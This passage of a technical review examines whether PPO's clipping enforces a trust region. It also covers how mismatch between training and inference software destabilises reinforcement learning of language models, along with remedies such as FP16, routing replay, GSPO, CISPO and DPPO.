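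Later steps can also push a clipped action's ratio further out. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved that any sufficiently small step does this when the gradient of the whole objective points in a direction that moves the ratio outwards. They found that this condition held for between 25% and 45% of a million samples from benchmark tasks, depending on the task.

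Shared weights are one reason that clipping doesn't keep ratios within its limits. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a policy that has only one working feature, whose value differs between two situations. Suppose an action has a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage in both situations, and the feature is twice as large in the second. The ratio in the second situation reaches 1.2 first, and clipping removes that situation's gradient. But the gradient from the first situation keeps changing the shared weights until the ratio there also reaches 1.2, by which time the ratio in the second is 1.38. If the feature has opposite signs in the two situations, an update that makes the action more likely in one makes it less likely in the other.

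Even if the ratio were held perfectly for sampled actions, the probabilities of unsampled actions could still change. Suppose a policy has three actions with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and the batch contains only the first. An update could leave the first at 50%, raise the second to almost 50% and cut the third to one in a million. The ratio for the sampled action is exactly 1, but the KL divergence from old to new is 2.9 nats, and it grows without limit as the third probability approaches zero. Wang and colleagues prove the general result for three or more actions, and for the bell-shaped distributions that robot policies use. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the same objection to clipping in language-model training.

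If clipping did keep the ratio of every action in every situation between 0.8 and 1.2, total variation could not exceed 0.1 anywhere. That would be a genuine trust region, but TRPO's bound would still be vacuous at that distance with ordinary settings.

### Ratios and KL divergence during training

Engstrom and colleagues recorded the largest ratio and the average KL divergence on Humanoid every 25 iterations. The largest ratios of PPO and PPO-M consistently exceeded the limit. TRPO, which does not try to limit ratios, also exceeded it. Wang and colleagues found maximum ratios above 4 on all their robot tasks, although the upper limit was 1.2. On three of the tasks, more than 30% of sampled ratios fell outside the interval.

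In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) measured the smallest and largest probability ratios on Ant, a four-legged robot. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the best setting in their test, ratios ran from about 0.007 to 4.48, even though the learning rate fell steadily to zero. The ratios grew further with more passes over each batch.

However, in the runs by Engstrom and colleagues, both versions of PPO kept the average KL divergence low compared with TRPO's limit of 0.07, and measurements on fresh trajectories were similar to those on the training batch. This is substantial evidence against the claim that PPO has no trust region, because TRPO also limits average KL in practice. It doesn't restore the theorem, which in its original form requires a limit on the worst-case KL. The agents also used the best hyperparameters from a search. Settings that let the policy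 move too far would probably have scored badly and been excluded, so the measurements show that successful runs have a small average KL, but not that clipping keeps it small.

The details also changed the KL divergence. With them, it rose until about halfway through training and then fell, but it tended to keep rising without them, even though the clipped objective was the same.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the distance between successive policies can depend on network size, which is not part of the objective. When the policy network's two layers grew from 64 units each to 400 and 300, with PPO's other settings unchanged, PPO's average score on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61, and the average KL divergence of an update was about 34 times as high. TRPO, which limits KL divergence explicitly, scored 2,828 with the small network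 and 2,909 with the large one in the same codebase. The explicit limit thus made the method far less sensitive to network size on Hopper. It did not guarantee good learning, since TRPO did poorly with both networks on HalfCheetah, another running robot.

Limiting the distance between the old and new policies more strictly often improved scores. Wang and colleagues added a penalty that applies when the KL divergence in a situation exceeds a threshold and the action's surrogate has not fallen. This raised the average reward on Walker2d from 3,276 to 4,085 but lowered it on Swimmer from 100 to 94. Sun and colleagues removed clipping and stopped the passes over a batch once the average of $|r-1|$ exceeded a threshold. Their method did significantly better than PPO across many robot tasks. These results support the idea of a trust region but are evidence against relying on clipping to enforce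 it.

### Removing clipping altogether

Engstrom and colleagues also trained PPO with its implementation details but without clipping. It scored slightly higher than standard PPO on Humanoid and slightly lower on Hopper, with overlapping confidence intervals in both cases. On Walker2d it scored 425 points lower, which is more than the uncertainty in the averages. They conclude that clipping is not necessary for high performance.

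Wang and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite. They accept that clipping cannot strictly limit the policy, but call it indispensable. When they raised $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.6, or removed clipping, the algorithm failed on all their robot tasks and its performance fluctuated dramatically. With $\epsilon=0.6$, the KL divergence reached 40 nats in some situations.

Different learning rates probably explain much of this disagreement. The search by Engstrom and colleagues selected policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower for PPO without clipping than for standard PPO. Wang and colleagues list 0.0003 for their robot experiments, at least four times the highest rate that the search selected for PPO without clipping. Training can work without clipping if the steps are small enough, but removing clipping may make training fail if it was what kept the new policy close to the old one.

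A lower learning rate may not fully substitute for keeping the policy near its recent past, though. Beukman and colleagues trained one policy to control 512 differently shaped robots, using a version of PPO in which they could adjust how strongly the policy was kept near its recent past. When this was too weak, performance was worse at every learning rate they tried.

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk et al., 2020) provides the largest body of evidence in favour of trust regions. The researchers built more than 50 design choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five robot tasks. For each group of related choices, they drew settings at random and compared the 95th percentile of the scores, roughly the best score a user could expect from trying 20 configurations. PPO's objective did best on four of the five tasks and was among the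 best on the fifth. The two objectives that do nothing to keep the new policy near the old one did worse on every task, and the researchers conclude that keeping the two close is crucial for learning from few samples. Adding a separate KL penalty or constraint to PPO rarely helped.

This does not contradict the result of Engstrom and colleagues, who removed clipping but kept the importance ratio, because they searched specifically for settings that worked without clipping. Andrychowicz and colleagues estimated which objective works best with a more modest search.

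### How well the surrogate predicts reward

The theorems assume exact advantages and expectations. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured how far ordinary training departs from that assumption. Standard programs compute each update from about 2,000 pairs of a situation and an action. The paper estimated a "true" gradient on Humanoid from ten million pairs and measured its cosine similarity to gradients from smaller samples. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. At the usual sample size, the similarity was low, and sometimes zero or negative. It fell as training progressed and was lower on harder tasks.

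The agents still improved. A gradient with low similarity can help, since a step with a similarity of 0.1 raises the objective at a tenth of the rate of a step of the same length in the ideal direction, and errors in different directions partly cancel over many updates. But when similarity is this low, a single update doesn't reliably improve the agent.

The value network was inaccurate as well. It fitted its training targets closely, including on new data, but on Walker2d its estimates differed from the policy's actual returns by about 50%. Even so, agents trained without any such estimate to subtract earned almost ten times less reward.

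Ilyas and colleagues then compared the surrogate with the true reward along the direction of each update, using a million pairs to estimate the reward at every point. Early in training, the two agreed fairly well. Later, the surrogate estimated from the usual 2,000 pairs often rose where the true reward fell. With several orders of magnitude more samples, TRPO's surrogate tracked the true reward much more closely, but they still consistently found PPO steps that lowered the true reward.

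TRPO's original robot experiments used batches roughly 25 to 500 times as large as in these tests. Its failure at 2,000 pairs was therefore partly due to sampling error, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the result weakens the case against TRPO's theory.

Recent work on much larger batches supports the same conclusion. Beukman and colleagues compare a PPO iteration to one step of noisy optimisation, where the step size is the distance the policy moves and the noise comes from the limited batch. If steps are too large for the noise, the policy moves around a good solution without settling on it. In their locomotion task, agents that had stopped improving started learning again as soon as the restraint on distance was strengthened, and performance fell again when it was loosened. On Kinetix, a collection of two-dimensional physics tasks, standard settings stopped improving before ten billion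 simulated steps. With more than a million environments running in parallel, PPO improved steadily up to a trillion steps. The theorems guarantee this kind of steady improvement, but here it came from more data and suitable step sizes, and no bound certified it in advance.

### Codebases, random seeds and tuning

Henderson and colleagues had already shown that implementations of the same algorithm can perform very differently. They ran three public implementations of TRPO five times each, with the same hyperparameters. On HalfCheetah the averages were 1,939, 834 and 205. The implementation that averaged 205 was the best of the three on Hopper, so none of them was simply broken. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that code-level details might explain these differences.

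Random variation makes such comparisons harder. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed by a statistically significant amount, as if they came from different algorithms. Many papers at the time reported five runs or fewer. Engstrom and colleagues averaged each result over at least 80 agents, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the larger differences they found.

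Andrychowicz and colleagues found that starting with smaller weights in the last layer of the policy network raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. This was one of the largest effects they found, although the detail is one of the least discussed. They recommend making these weights a hundred times smaller than the others, which makes the robot's first actions nearly independent of what it observes. Value clipping hurt performance at every threshold.

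The two large ablations differ on annealing. Engstrom and colleagues found it important on Humanoid and Walker2d, while Andrychowicz and colleagues saw only very small gains, except on Ant, where the gain was 15%. This is not surprising, because the benefit of one detail depends on the others and on how much each version is tuned. The size of an effect in these studies is therefore a poor guide to its size in another program.

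### When performance collapses

In the most serious failures, agents learn well and then lose what they learned. Moalla and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari video games and four simulated robots, with five runs per setting. They tracked the rank of the policy's features, which is the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the network's last hidden layer. When the rank is low, the network represents different situations in nearly the same way.

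The rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of eight robot experiments (four robots, each with two kinds of activation function). Performance collapsed in three of the games and on three of the robots. More passes over each batch made the collapse happen earlier. After a complete collapse, the policy chose actions nearly at random, with the same probabilities in every situation, and further training could not repair it.

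Clipping failed most severely in these same periods. While the features were varied, their quality had no clear relation to the size of the ratio violations, but as the rank fell to single digits, ratios went far outside the interval. This happens because, as in the one-feature example, when the network represents all situations alike, an update for one of them changes the policy in all of them. Moalla and colleagues argue that each problem makes the other worse. To test this, they added a penalty on changes in the features themselves. The penalty reduced the ratio violations and prevented the collapse in the two games for which they report its effects in most detail. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, but the penalty also affects learning in other ways, so it does not isolate the trust region as the cause.

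Policies can also deteriorate by becoming too predictable. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links a collapse in the spread of PPO's action distribution to PPO's declining ability to learn. This failure differs from the near-random behaviour in these games.

### What small networks leave open

The main experiments by Engstrom and colleagues used policy networks with two layers of 64 units. Several of their nine details have no direct equivalent in post-training. A pretrained model already has its weights, so the scale of random initial weights doesn't matter, and its inputs are tokens, which need no rescaling. Other details have equivalents. For example, GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group, and language-model developers also choose learning-rate schedules and limits on the gradient. The robot experiments are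 a reason to test these choices, but we cannot use them to predict the size of the effects.

The noise measurements don't transfer directly either. A batch of 2,000 robot steps may contain only a few complete runs, whereas one iteration of the loop in *DeepSeek-R1* used thousands of separate responses, but each response received only one score, regardless of its length. Moalla and colleagues also caution that their networks had no normalisation layers and were not Transformers, the design behind current language models, so the collapse they describe may take another form in language models or not occur.

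The robot policies also started from random weights, so they had no earlier abilities or safe habits that training could damage. The experimenters judged them almost entirely by their reward. These studies therefore cannot show whether a change in the code affects behaviour that the reward does not measure, which is the main concern when developers train a capable model further.

The arguments about clipping also apply to language models, because they don't depend on the network's size or initial weights. They matter most when developers make only one update per batch, because only the gradient and the optimiser's settings then determine how far the policy moves.

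## Measurements and developers' reports from large training runs

The improvement theorems compare a new policy with the rollout policy that generated the samples. Language-model developers who make only one update per batch aim for the simplest case, on-policy training, in which the policy being updated also generated the samples. In most large systems, however, the rollout policy differs from the policy being updated before the update begins, because the inference and training software assign different probabilities to the same tokens even when they load the same weights.

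Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this training-inference mismatch in Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The inference program vLLM generated responses, and the training program FSDP recomputed every token's probability. For certain tokens, the probability was 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP.

### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers round numbers after each operation, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Most language-model training uses BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 in this format gives 1 again, because the result rounds down, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. But a program that first adds the two small numbers gets 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078. (Real programs often keep more digits while they add, which makes the errors smaller but does not remove them.)

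Inference and training software add numbers in different orders. Inference software produces one token at a time, while training software processes a finished response in parallel. Each has its own kernels, the low-level routines for operations such as matrix multiplication, and each divides the work differently among processors. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* that the order can even depend on how many other responses the inference software is handling at that moment. The rollout policy is therefore not the fixed function of the weights and the prompt that the theorems assume.

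In some newer model designs, the training and inference software also use different algorithms. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) describes a type of layer that training software computes in chunks and inference software computes token by token. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but the layer's outputs differed by up to 0.25.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding error can cause a large change. In each layer, a router sends each token through only the few subnetworks, called experts, that have the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied for the last place, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the token goes through a different expert in training than in generation. Ma and colleagues compared the training and generation programs on 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. About 10% of the routers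 picked different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

### What one routing flip does to an update

Li and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a flip changes a token's probability from 0.9 in generation to about 0.001 in training. They put the importance ratio at about 900, but they have inverted it. The ratio is the training probability divided by the generation probability, so here it is 0.001/0.9, or about 0.0011. It would be 900 if the token's probability were 0.001 in generation and 0.9 in training.

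In PPO, a token with a ratio of 0.0011 has almost no effect on the update. Clipping removes its gradient if the advantage is negative, and the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 900 if the advantage is positive. A ratio of 900 is more dangerous. Clipping again removes the gradient if the advantage is positive, but if it is negative, PPO's objective uses the unclipped term, so the token counts 900 times as much as at a ratio of 1. The update therefore pushes the token's probability down even if the token leads to good answers as often as to bad ones. The inference software would sample such a token only once in a thousand visits to that context, but a single batch can contain millions of tokens.

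The full importance ratio is a product of two factors. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ stands for the training software's probability before the update,

$$\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}\times\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

The first factor is the mismatch, and the second is the effect of the updates. Many training programs keep only the second factor by recomputing the old probability with the training software. On the first update the ratio is then exactly 1 for every token, so the mismatch cannot trigger clipping. But the samples still come from $\mu$. In Li and colleagues' example, the gradient would be computed as if a token that the inference software chose nine times out of ten were a rare choice.

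### Stale and truncated samples

Many systems generate new responses while training continues, so the text may come from weights that are several updates old. *Rollout Correction*, in the documentation of the widely used training framework verl, lists such stale weights among the causes of instability and collapse. A single response can even come from more than one version of the model. *[WIP] Partial Rollout vs Consistent Rollout in LLM RL* describes how Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 stopped unfinished responses once it had enough samples for an update, and later continued them with the new weights, so that a few long responses no longer held up the whole batch.

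Sampling settings also change the rollout policy. Inference software often samples only from the most probable tokens, for example those that together make up 95% of the probability. Excluded tokens then have zero probability, and the rest become about 1.05 times as likely. If the training software ignores this cut-off, its ratios are wrong even when both programs compute identical probabilities before the cut-off. Yao and colleagues found that the version of vLLM they used could not directly report the probabilities it sampled from.

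### How large the mismatch is

*LLM-RL Training Stability* (Lu, 2025), a review of published work on the problem, reports that the mismatch also depends on the type of GPU. The table compares those figures with measurements by Ma and colleagues and with a run by the company Fireworks that Jiang describes. All are average per-token KL divergences between the inference and training software, though the estimators differ.

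| Setting | KL per token, in nats | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without experts | 0.00064 | Ma and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with experts | 0.0015 | Ma and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 at Fireworks | 0.013 | Jiang |
| H20 GPUs | 0.0005 to 0.001 | Lu |
| L20 GPUs | 0.001 to 0.01 | Lu |
| A100 GPUs | 0.01 to 1 | Lu |

At 0.0015 nats per token, the training and inference software diverge by 6.3 nats over a 4,096-token response before any update. By the coin inequality, an output with a one-in-a-million probability in the training software could appear in about half the responses from the inference software. That worst case is unrealistic for scattered rounding errors, but a proof based on average KL could not rule it out.

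Averages also hide the tokens with extreme differences. Ma and colleagues counted tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of 2 between the two programs, and found about ten times as many in the mixture-of-experts model as in the model without experts. Extreme differences can also occur in models without experts. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest difference in probability was 1.0 for Qwen2.5-32B, which has no experts, and about 0.4 for a model with half a billion parameters on easier problems. The largest difference grew with the length of the response and with differences in how the two programs split the work across GPUs.

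### Whether mismatch causes training to collapse

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), researchers at ByteDance, began to suspect the mismatch after four failed runs. They were training Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO to solve problems over several turns using tools. In each run, the model learned steadily for a while, then the gradients exploded and the model collapsed. Standard fixes did not help. Two of the runs made only one update per batch, so stale samples from earlier minibatches could not explain their failure. Lu suggests in a review that training with tools is vulnerable because tools often return text unlike anything the model would write, which leads the model to produce more low-probability tokens, where the mismatch is worst.

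These failures make mismatch a plausible cause but do not isolate its effect. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates it using VeXact, an inference program that reproduces the training software's probabilities bit for bit. The experiments compared VeXact with vLLM and kept everything else the same. The first used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which makes one update per batch and has no clipping. With Qwen3-30B-A3B and vLLM, training went well until about step 280. The training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on the 2024 AIME contest fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, both kept improving, and the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score 0.534.

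Further runs used GRPO on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. VeXact kept the training reward at around 0.93. With vLLM, when the denominator of the ratio was the old probability from the training software, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and later dropped to nearly zero. When the denominator was the old probability from the inference software, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. The main result held for three random seeds, a Llama model and a second set of problems. This is good evidence that mismatch alone can cause a collapse, although all the tasks were mathematical.

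Using the correct denominator does not solve the problem, because the gradient still comes from the training software's probabilities. An update can raise a token's probability in the training software and lower it in the inference software. In a short test on grade-school mathematics, 17.3% of token probabilities moved opposite to the sign of their advantage when the rollouts came from vLLM, compared with none with VeXact.

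The usual KL measurements gave no early warning in the runs that recomputed the old probabilities. They compared the training software's old and new probabilities, so they left out the mismatch between the two programs. They stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Lu therefore recommends that developers track the KL divergence between the two programs directly. A sudden rise in this divergence often comes shortly before a collapse.

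Mismatch does not harm every run. Yao and colleagues found that its effect could be negligible on simple tasks. Jiang removed the mismatch from a mixture-of-experts model and saw no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps. But 50 steps may be too few to reveal any harm, since the vLLM run in the VeXact experiments did not begin to fail until step 280.

Training can also increase the mismatch. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the size of the mismatch depends on where the model is in weight space, and that smaller updates can suppress it. A developer therefore can't measure the rounding error once at the start and assume it will stay the same. If an update moves the weights to a region where the two programs disagree more, the next gradient will be less accurate and may make the disagreement worse. Limiting the step size could help prevent this, a benefit that doesn't depend on the improvement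 theorems.

### Remedies and what they cost

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the mismatch by switching from BF16 to FP16. (Qi is also the first author of the DPPO paper.) The two formats have the same number of bits, but FP16 uses more of them for precision and fewer for range. Near 1, its numbers are eight times as close together. In the earlier example, both orders of addition give about 1.0059 in FP16. BF16 became standard because its wide range helps to keep pretraining stable, but Qi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning needs this range less, since pretraining has already settled the size of the weights.

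The comparison used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should eventually reach nearly 100% on them. The test was run in two training frameworks, verl and Oat. Ordinary GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73% in one and 84% in the other before it collapsed. In FP16, even the plain policy gradient with importance ratios and no clipping was stable and did better than every BF16 method tested. FP16 also gave more stable runs or higher rewards on a 14-billion-parameter model and on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

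A more radical solution is to make the training and inference programs agree bit for bit. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how developers of vLLM and the training program TorchTitan checked every kernel call in the forward computation and made both programs use equivalent operations. IsoExec does the same for more kinds of model. It fixes the order of additions in advance, so splitting the work differently among GPUs no longer changes the result.

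Ma and colleagues' method, routing replay, records which experts the inference software chose for each token and makes the training software use the same ones. The gradient can still change the router's scores. Rounding differences remain, but they can no longer cause the training software to use different experts for a token.

Other methods leave the mismatch in place and correct the gradient for it. Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's gradient by the mismatch factor $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$ but caps this factor so that a value such as 900 cannot dominate the update. Liu and colleagues instead use the ratio for the whole response and discard the response if its ratio is too high. Their method corrects the gradient more accurately but slows learning. At the KL measured for Qwen3-8B, a typical 4,096-token response would have a ratio of about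 0.07, so most responses would contribute little to the gradient.

| Remedy | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 for training and inference | Mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller; 99% on the test problems | No loss of speed; possible overflow in very large models |
| 32-bit inference with BF16 training | No collapse | Inference nearly three times slower |
| Identical kernels in vLLM and TorchTitan | KL of exactly zero; higher reward over 100 steps | Training 2.4 times slower |
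| IsoExec | No mismatch in the operations it covers; no clear gain over 50 steps | 25% more time |
| Routing replay | KL halved to 0.00075; extreme tokens ten times rarer | 3.45% slower, with some extra memory |
| Truncated importance sampling per token | Later collapse, after peaks of 82% and 88% | An extra pass, about a quarter of training computation |
| Discarding whole responses | No collapse; peak of 95% | The same extra pass, and slow learning |

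The percentages in the second column come from the 1,460 test problems. FP16 has the largest effect for the resources it uses in this comparison, though Qi and colleagues do not claim that it suits every model. Developers also have a reason to accept more mismatch, because 8-bit inference increases it but can save a lot of time. Yao and colleagues found that generating text took about 70% of the training time for their 32-billion-parameter model. With truncated importance sampling, 8-bit inference matched the performance of 16-bit inference in their tests.

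Two corrections can work better together than alone. In the VeXact experiments, capping the factor for single tokens and also discarding responses with a large accumulated mismatch gave results close to those of exact matching. But the thresholds were easier to judge because the results could be compared with an exact run. Developers without an exact run have to find the thresholds by trial and error.

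Another weakness of gradient corrections is that they help to optimise the policy as the training software computes it, while users receive responses from the inference software. In the test by Qi and colleagues, the best stable correction in BF16 reached 34% on the 2024 AIME, against 39% for FP16. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to this gap between the training and inference policies. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, argue that the inference policy is the real objective. If they are right, even a valid proof that the training policy improves would not show that the inference policy does.

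### Sequence-level ratios and capped weights

Developers have also changed the step constraint itself. The Qwen team at Alibaba introduced GSPO, which replaces the separate ratio of each token with one ratio for the whole response, averaged over its length:

$$s(y)=\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO clips $s(y)$ and gives every token in the response the same weight, so a single outlier matters much less. If one token out of a thousand has a ratio of 900 and all the others have a ratio of 1, $s(y)$ is only 1.007. Reducing the effect of outliers helps in mixture-of-experts models, where an update can change the choice of experts and make a few token ratios extreme. In a test by Ma and colleagues with eight updates per batch, GRPO collapsed at step 120 but GSPO did not.

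However, a response's probability can change greatly even when $s(y)$ is near 1. In the example, the whole response has become 900 times as likely. GSPO's clipping is therefore a practical way to reduce noise, but it does not limit the distances in the improvement bounds. In the implementation that Qi and colleagues tested, GSPO did not use the inference software's probabilities, so it could not detect the mismatch. It still stayed stable for longer than GRPO with truncated importance sampling.

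MiniMax, another Chinese developer, introduced CISPO to keep the gradients that PPO's clipping removes. Rare tokens often reach a high ratio quickly, and some of them are important for reasoning. The tokens that GRPO clips most often include numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Thus", according to verl's *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO)*. CISPO caps the ratio, treats it as a constant weight, and applies the gradient

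$$\mathrm{clip}(r_t)\,\hat A_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$$

If a good token's ratio reaches 1.5 and the cap is 1.2, PPO stops raising its probability, while CISPO continues with a weight of 1.2. CISPO also handles the routing flip better than PPO, since it caps the weight of a bad token with a ratio of 900 too. But its formula doesn't stop the policy from moving further in the same direction. Qi and colleagues object in the DPPO paper that CISPO ignores the trust region, and according to verl's documentation, the mismatch grew in CISPO runs until they collapsed. That result comes from the developers of a competing method.

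### Published recipes

The table below collects published accounts of how several large models were trained. Most entries come from Lu's review or from papers that compare the methods, and the entry on models without a reference penalty comes from Lambert's book and lecture. A dash means the detail is missing from these accounts.

| Developer and model or method | Step constraint | Reference penalty | Response to mismatch | Stated reason |
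|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Token clipping with $\epsilon=10$ | Kept at 0.001; reference replaced every 400 updates | – | Tighter clipping removes the gradient for many tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Discards some bad responses that have moved too far | Kept, with a corrected KL estimate | Reuses expert choices and sampling cut-offs | Such responses may add harmful noise |
| Qwen (GSPO) | Clips one ratio per response | – | – | Token ratios are too noisy in long responses |
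| MiniMax (CISPO) | Caps the weight but keeps the gradient | – | 32-bit output layer | Clipping suppresses important rare tokens |
| Ant Group, Ring-1T (IcePop) | – | – | Ignores tokens whose mismatch factor is outside 0.5 to 5 | Mismatch varies between tokens |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3; Z.ai, GLM-5 | – | Dropped | – | – |

DeepSeek-V3.2's rule resembles PPO's clipping but applies to whole responses. It discards a response only if the advantage is negative and the new policy gives its tokens a much lower probability on average than the old one did. By then the model has already moved away from the bad response, and pushing it further would help little. The rule keeps all responses with a positive advantage because the model can still learn by imitating them. Averaging over the response's length avoids a bias against long responses. Liu and colleagues say that DeepSeek adopted this form of masking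 from their work.

Some developers respond to the mismatch in other ways. Cognition, which makes coding tools, used Liu and colleagues' whole-response correction to train a model called SWE-grep. The developers of KAT-Coder, a coding model, concluded that the main problem in mixture-of-experts models was random variation within the inference software itself, so they compute each old probability eight times with that software and use the average. According to Lu, this prevented the collapses they had seen after 60 to 80 steps in a 235-billion-parameter model and shortened training time by 10% to 20%.

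None of the comparisons by Lu, Ma and colleagues or Qi and colleagues includes a recipe from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so this literature doesn't show which step constraint those companies use, whether they keep a reference penalty, or how large their mismatch is.

A successful model shows that its recipe can work at that scale, but not which parts were necessary unless the developers also ran ablations. Developers also have more reason to publish the recipes of finished models than those of failed runs. They may correctly observe that a new constraint stabilised training but be wrong about why. When Qi and colleagues switched from BF16 to FP16, the differences between the algorithms they compared almost disappeared. At least in that test, the more elaborate methods had mainly been compensating for rounding errors, so their advantage in BF16 was not evidence that they enforced a better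 trust region.

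## Language-model experiments that change the step constraint

In the FP16 tests, most of the differences between algorithms disappeared once the rounding errors shrank, so a large pretrained model might not need a trust region. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that such models seldom need one. Because a pretrained model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each position, they expected destructively large updates to be much rarer than for a robot policy that starts from random weights.

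They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on conversations that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, once with clipping and once without. The reward curves hardly differed. Across all their models and datasets, clipping was active less than 5% of the time in an average batch. A plain version of REINFORCE, which has no clipping, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, a measure of how often a judge prefers a model's answers. This second comparison is weak evidence about clipping because the two methods also compute advantages differently. Plain REINFORCE uses the reward that a response actually earned, whereas PPO relies partly on a value network's estimates for unfinished responses.

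The runs without clipping were still constrained, because the reward included a reference penalty. Ahmadian and colleagues call that penalty crucial, because the model's text becomes less coherent without it. The policy also changed slowly from one iteration to the next, so there was little to clip. A low clipping rate does not show that the clipped tokens are harmless, because a very small share of bad updates can ruin a run.

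### Limiting the shift in probability

Qi and colleagues also object to PPO's clipping, but they want to replace it with a better trust region. They argue that the importance ratio is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved. In their two examples given earlier, a rare token's ratio of 100 triggers clipping although hardly any probability has moved. A common token's ratio of 0.81 does not trigger it, although 0.19 of the probability has moved. Clipping therefore restricts rare tokens more tightly than common ones. The mismatch between training and inference software makes this worse, because rounding errors change the ratios of rare tokens far more than those of common ones.

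Their method, DPPO, keeps most of PPO's rule. It removes a token's gradient only if the update would push the ratio further from 1 and the policy has already moved too far in that context. The difference is that DPPO judges "too far" by total variation or KL divergence. Comparing full distributions over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens would take too much memory, so the simplest version reduces each distribution to a coin that shows either the sampled token or any other token. The total variation distance between the two coins is

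$$|\pi(y_t\mid s_t)-\mu(y_t\mid s_t)|$$

With a limit of 0.15, a token with a probability of 0.0001 can become about 1,500 times as likely before DPPO blocks it, while a token's probability can fall from 0.99 only to 0.84.

This binary approximation misses any change among the tokens that were not sampled. A richer version also tracks the 20 most probable tokens, which covered 99.4% of the probability at the start of one run and 99.9% after 100 steps. The two versions performed similarly on a 30-billion-parameter model, so the missed changes seem to matter little for scores. Both versions can still underestimate the true distance. DPPO also only removes gradients, so updates for other tokens can still move a token past the limit through the shared weights. The limit is more than a thousand times the largest shift at which the classical bound could guarantee an improvement over 4,096 tokens.

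Qi and colleagues tested their objection on a 1.7-billion-parameter model by switching off clipping only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. The model learned substantially faster. Removing both the upper and lower limits on the ratio worked best, while removing only the upper limit helped little. When only the lower limit was removed, the model learned quickly at first, but its output then lost its variety and the reward fell.

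### Which updates cause a collapse

Qi and colleagues studied stability using the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the 1,460 solvable mathematics problems from the FP16 tests. Each batch contained eight responses to each of 64 problems and was used for four updates. They chose BF16 because its larger rounding errors would expose unstable methods.

| Method | Restraint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with importance ratios | None | Mismatch grew until training collapsed |
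| CISPO | Caps each token's weight at 3 | Collapsed earlier |
| MiniRL | PPO clipping, measured from recomputed probabilities | Collapsed |
| MiniRL with capped weights | The same, with a cap of 3 | Collapsed earlier |
| DPPO | Total variation limit of 0.15 or KL limit of 0.05, measured from the inference software's probabilities | Stable, with nearly perfect reward |

They conclude that a trust region is essential even at very low learning rates. This is too general, because the unconstrained policy gradient was stable on the same problems in FP16. The table shows that a trust region can be essential when the training and inference software produce sufficiently different results.

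The starting point for the distance also mattered. When Qi and colleagues changed only this part of DPPO, measuring distance from probabilities recomputed by the training software, the mismatch grew and performance collapsed. As with clipping, a constraint that uses recomputed probabilities can't respond to the mismatch. Using the inference software's probabilities also avoids the extra computation.

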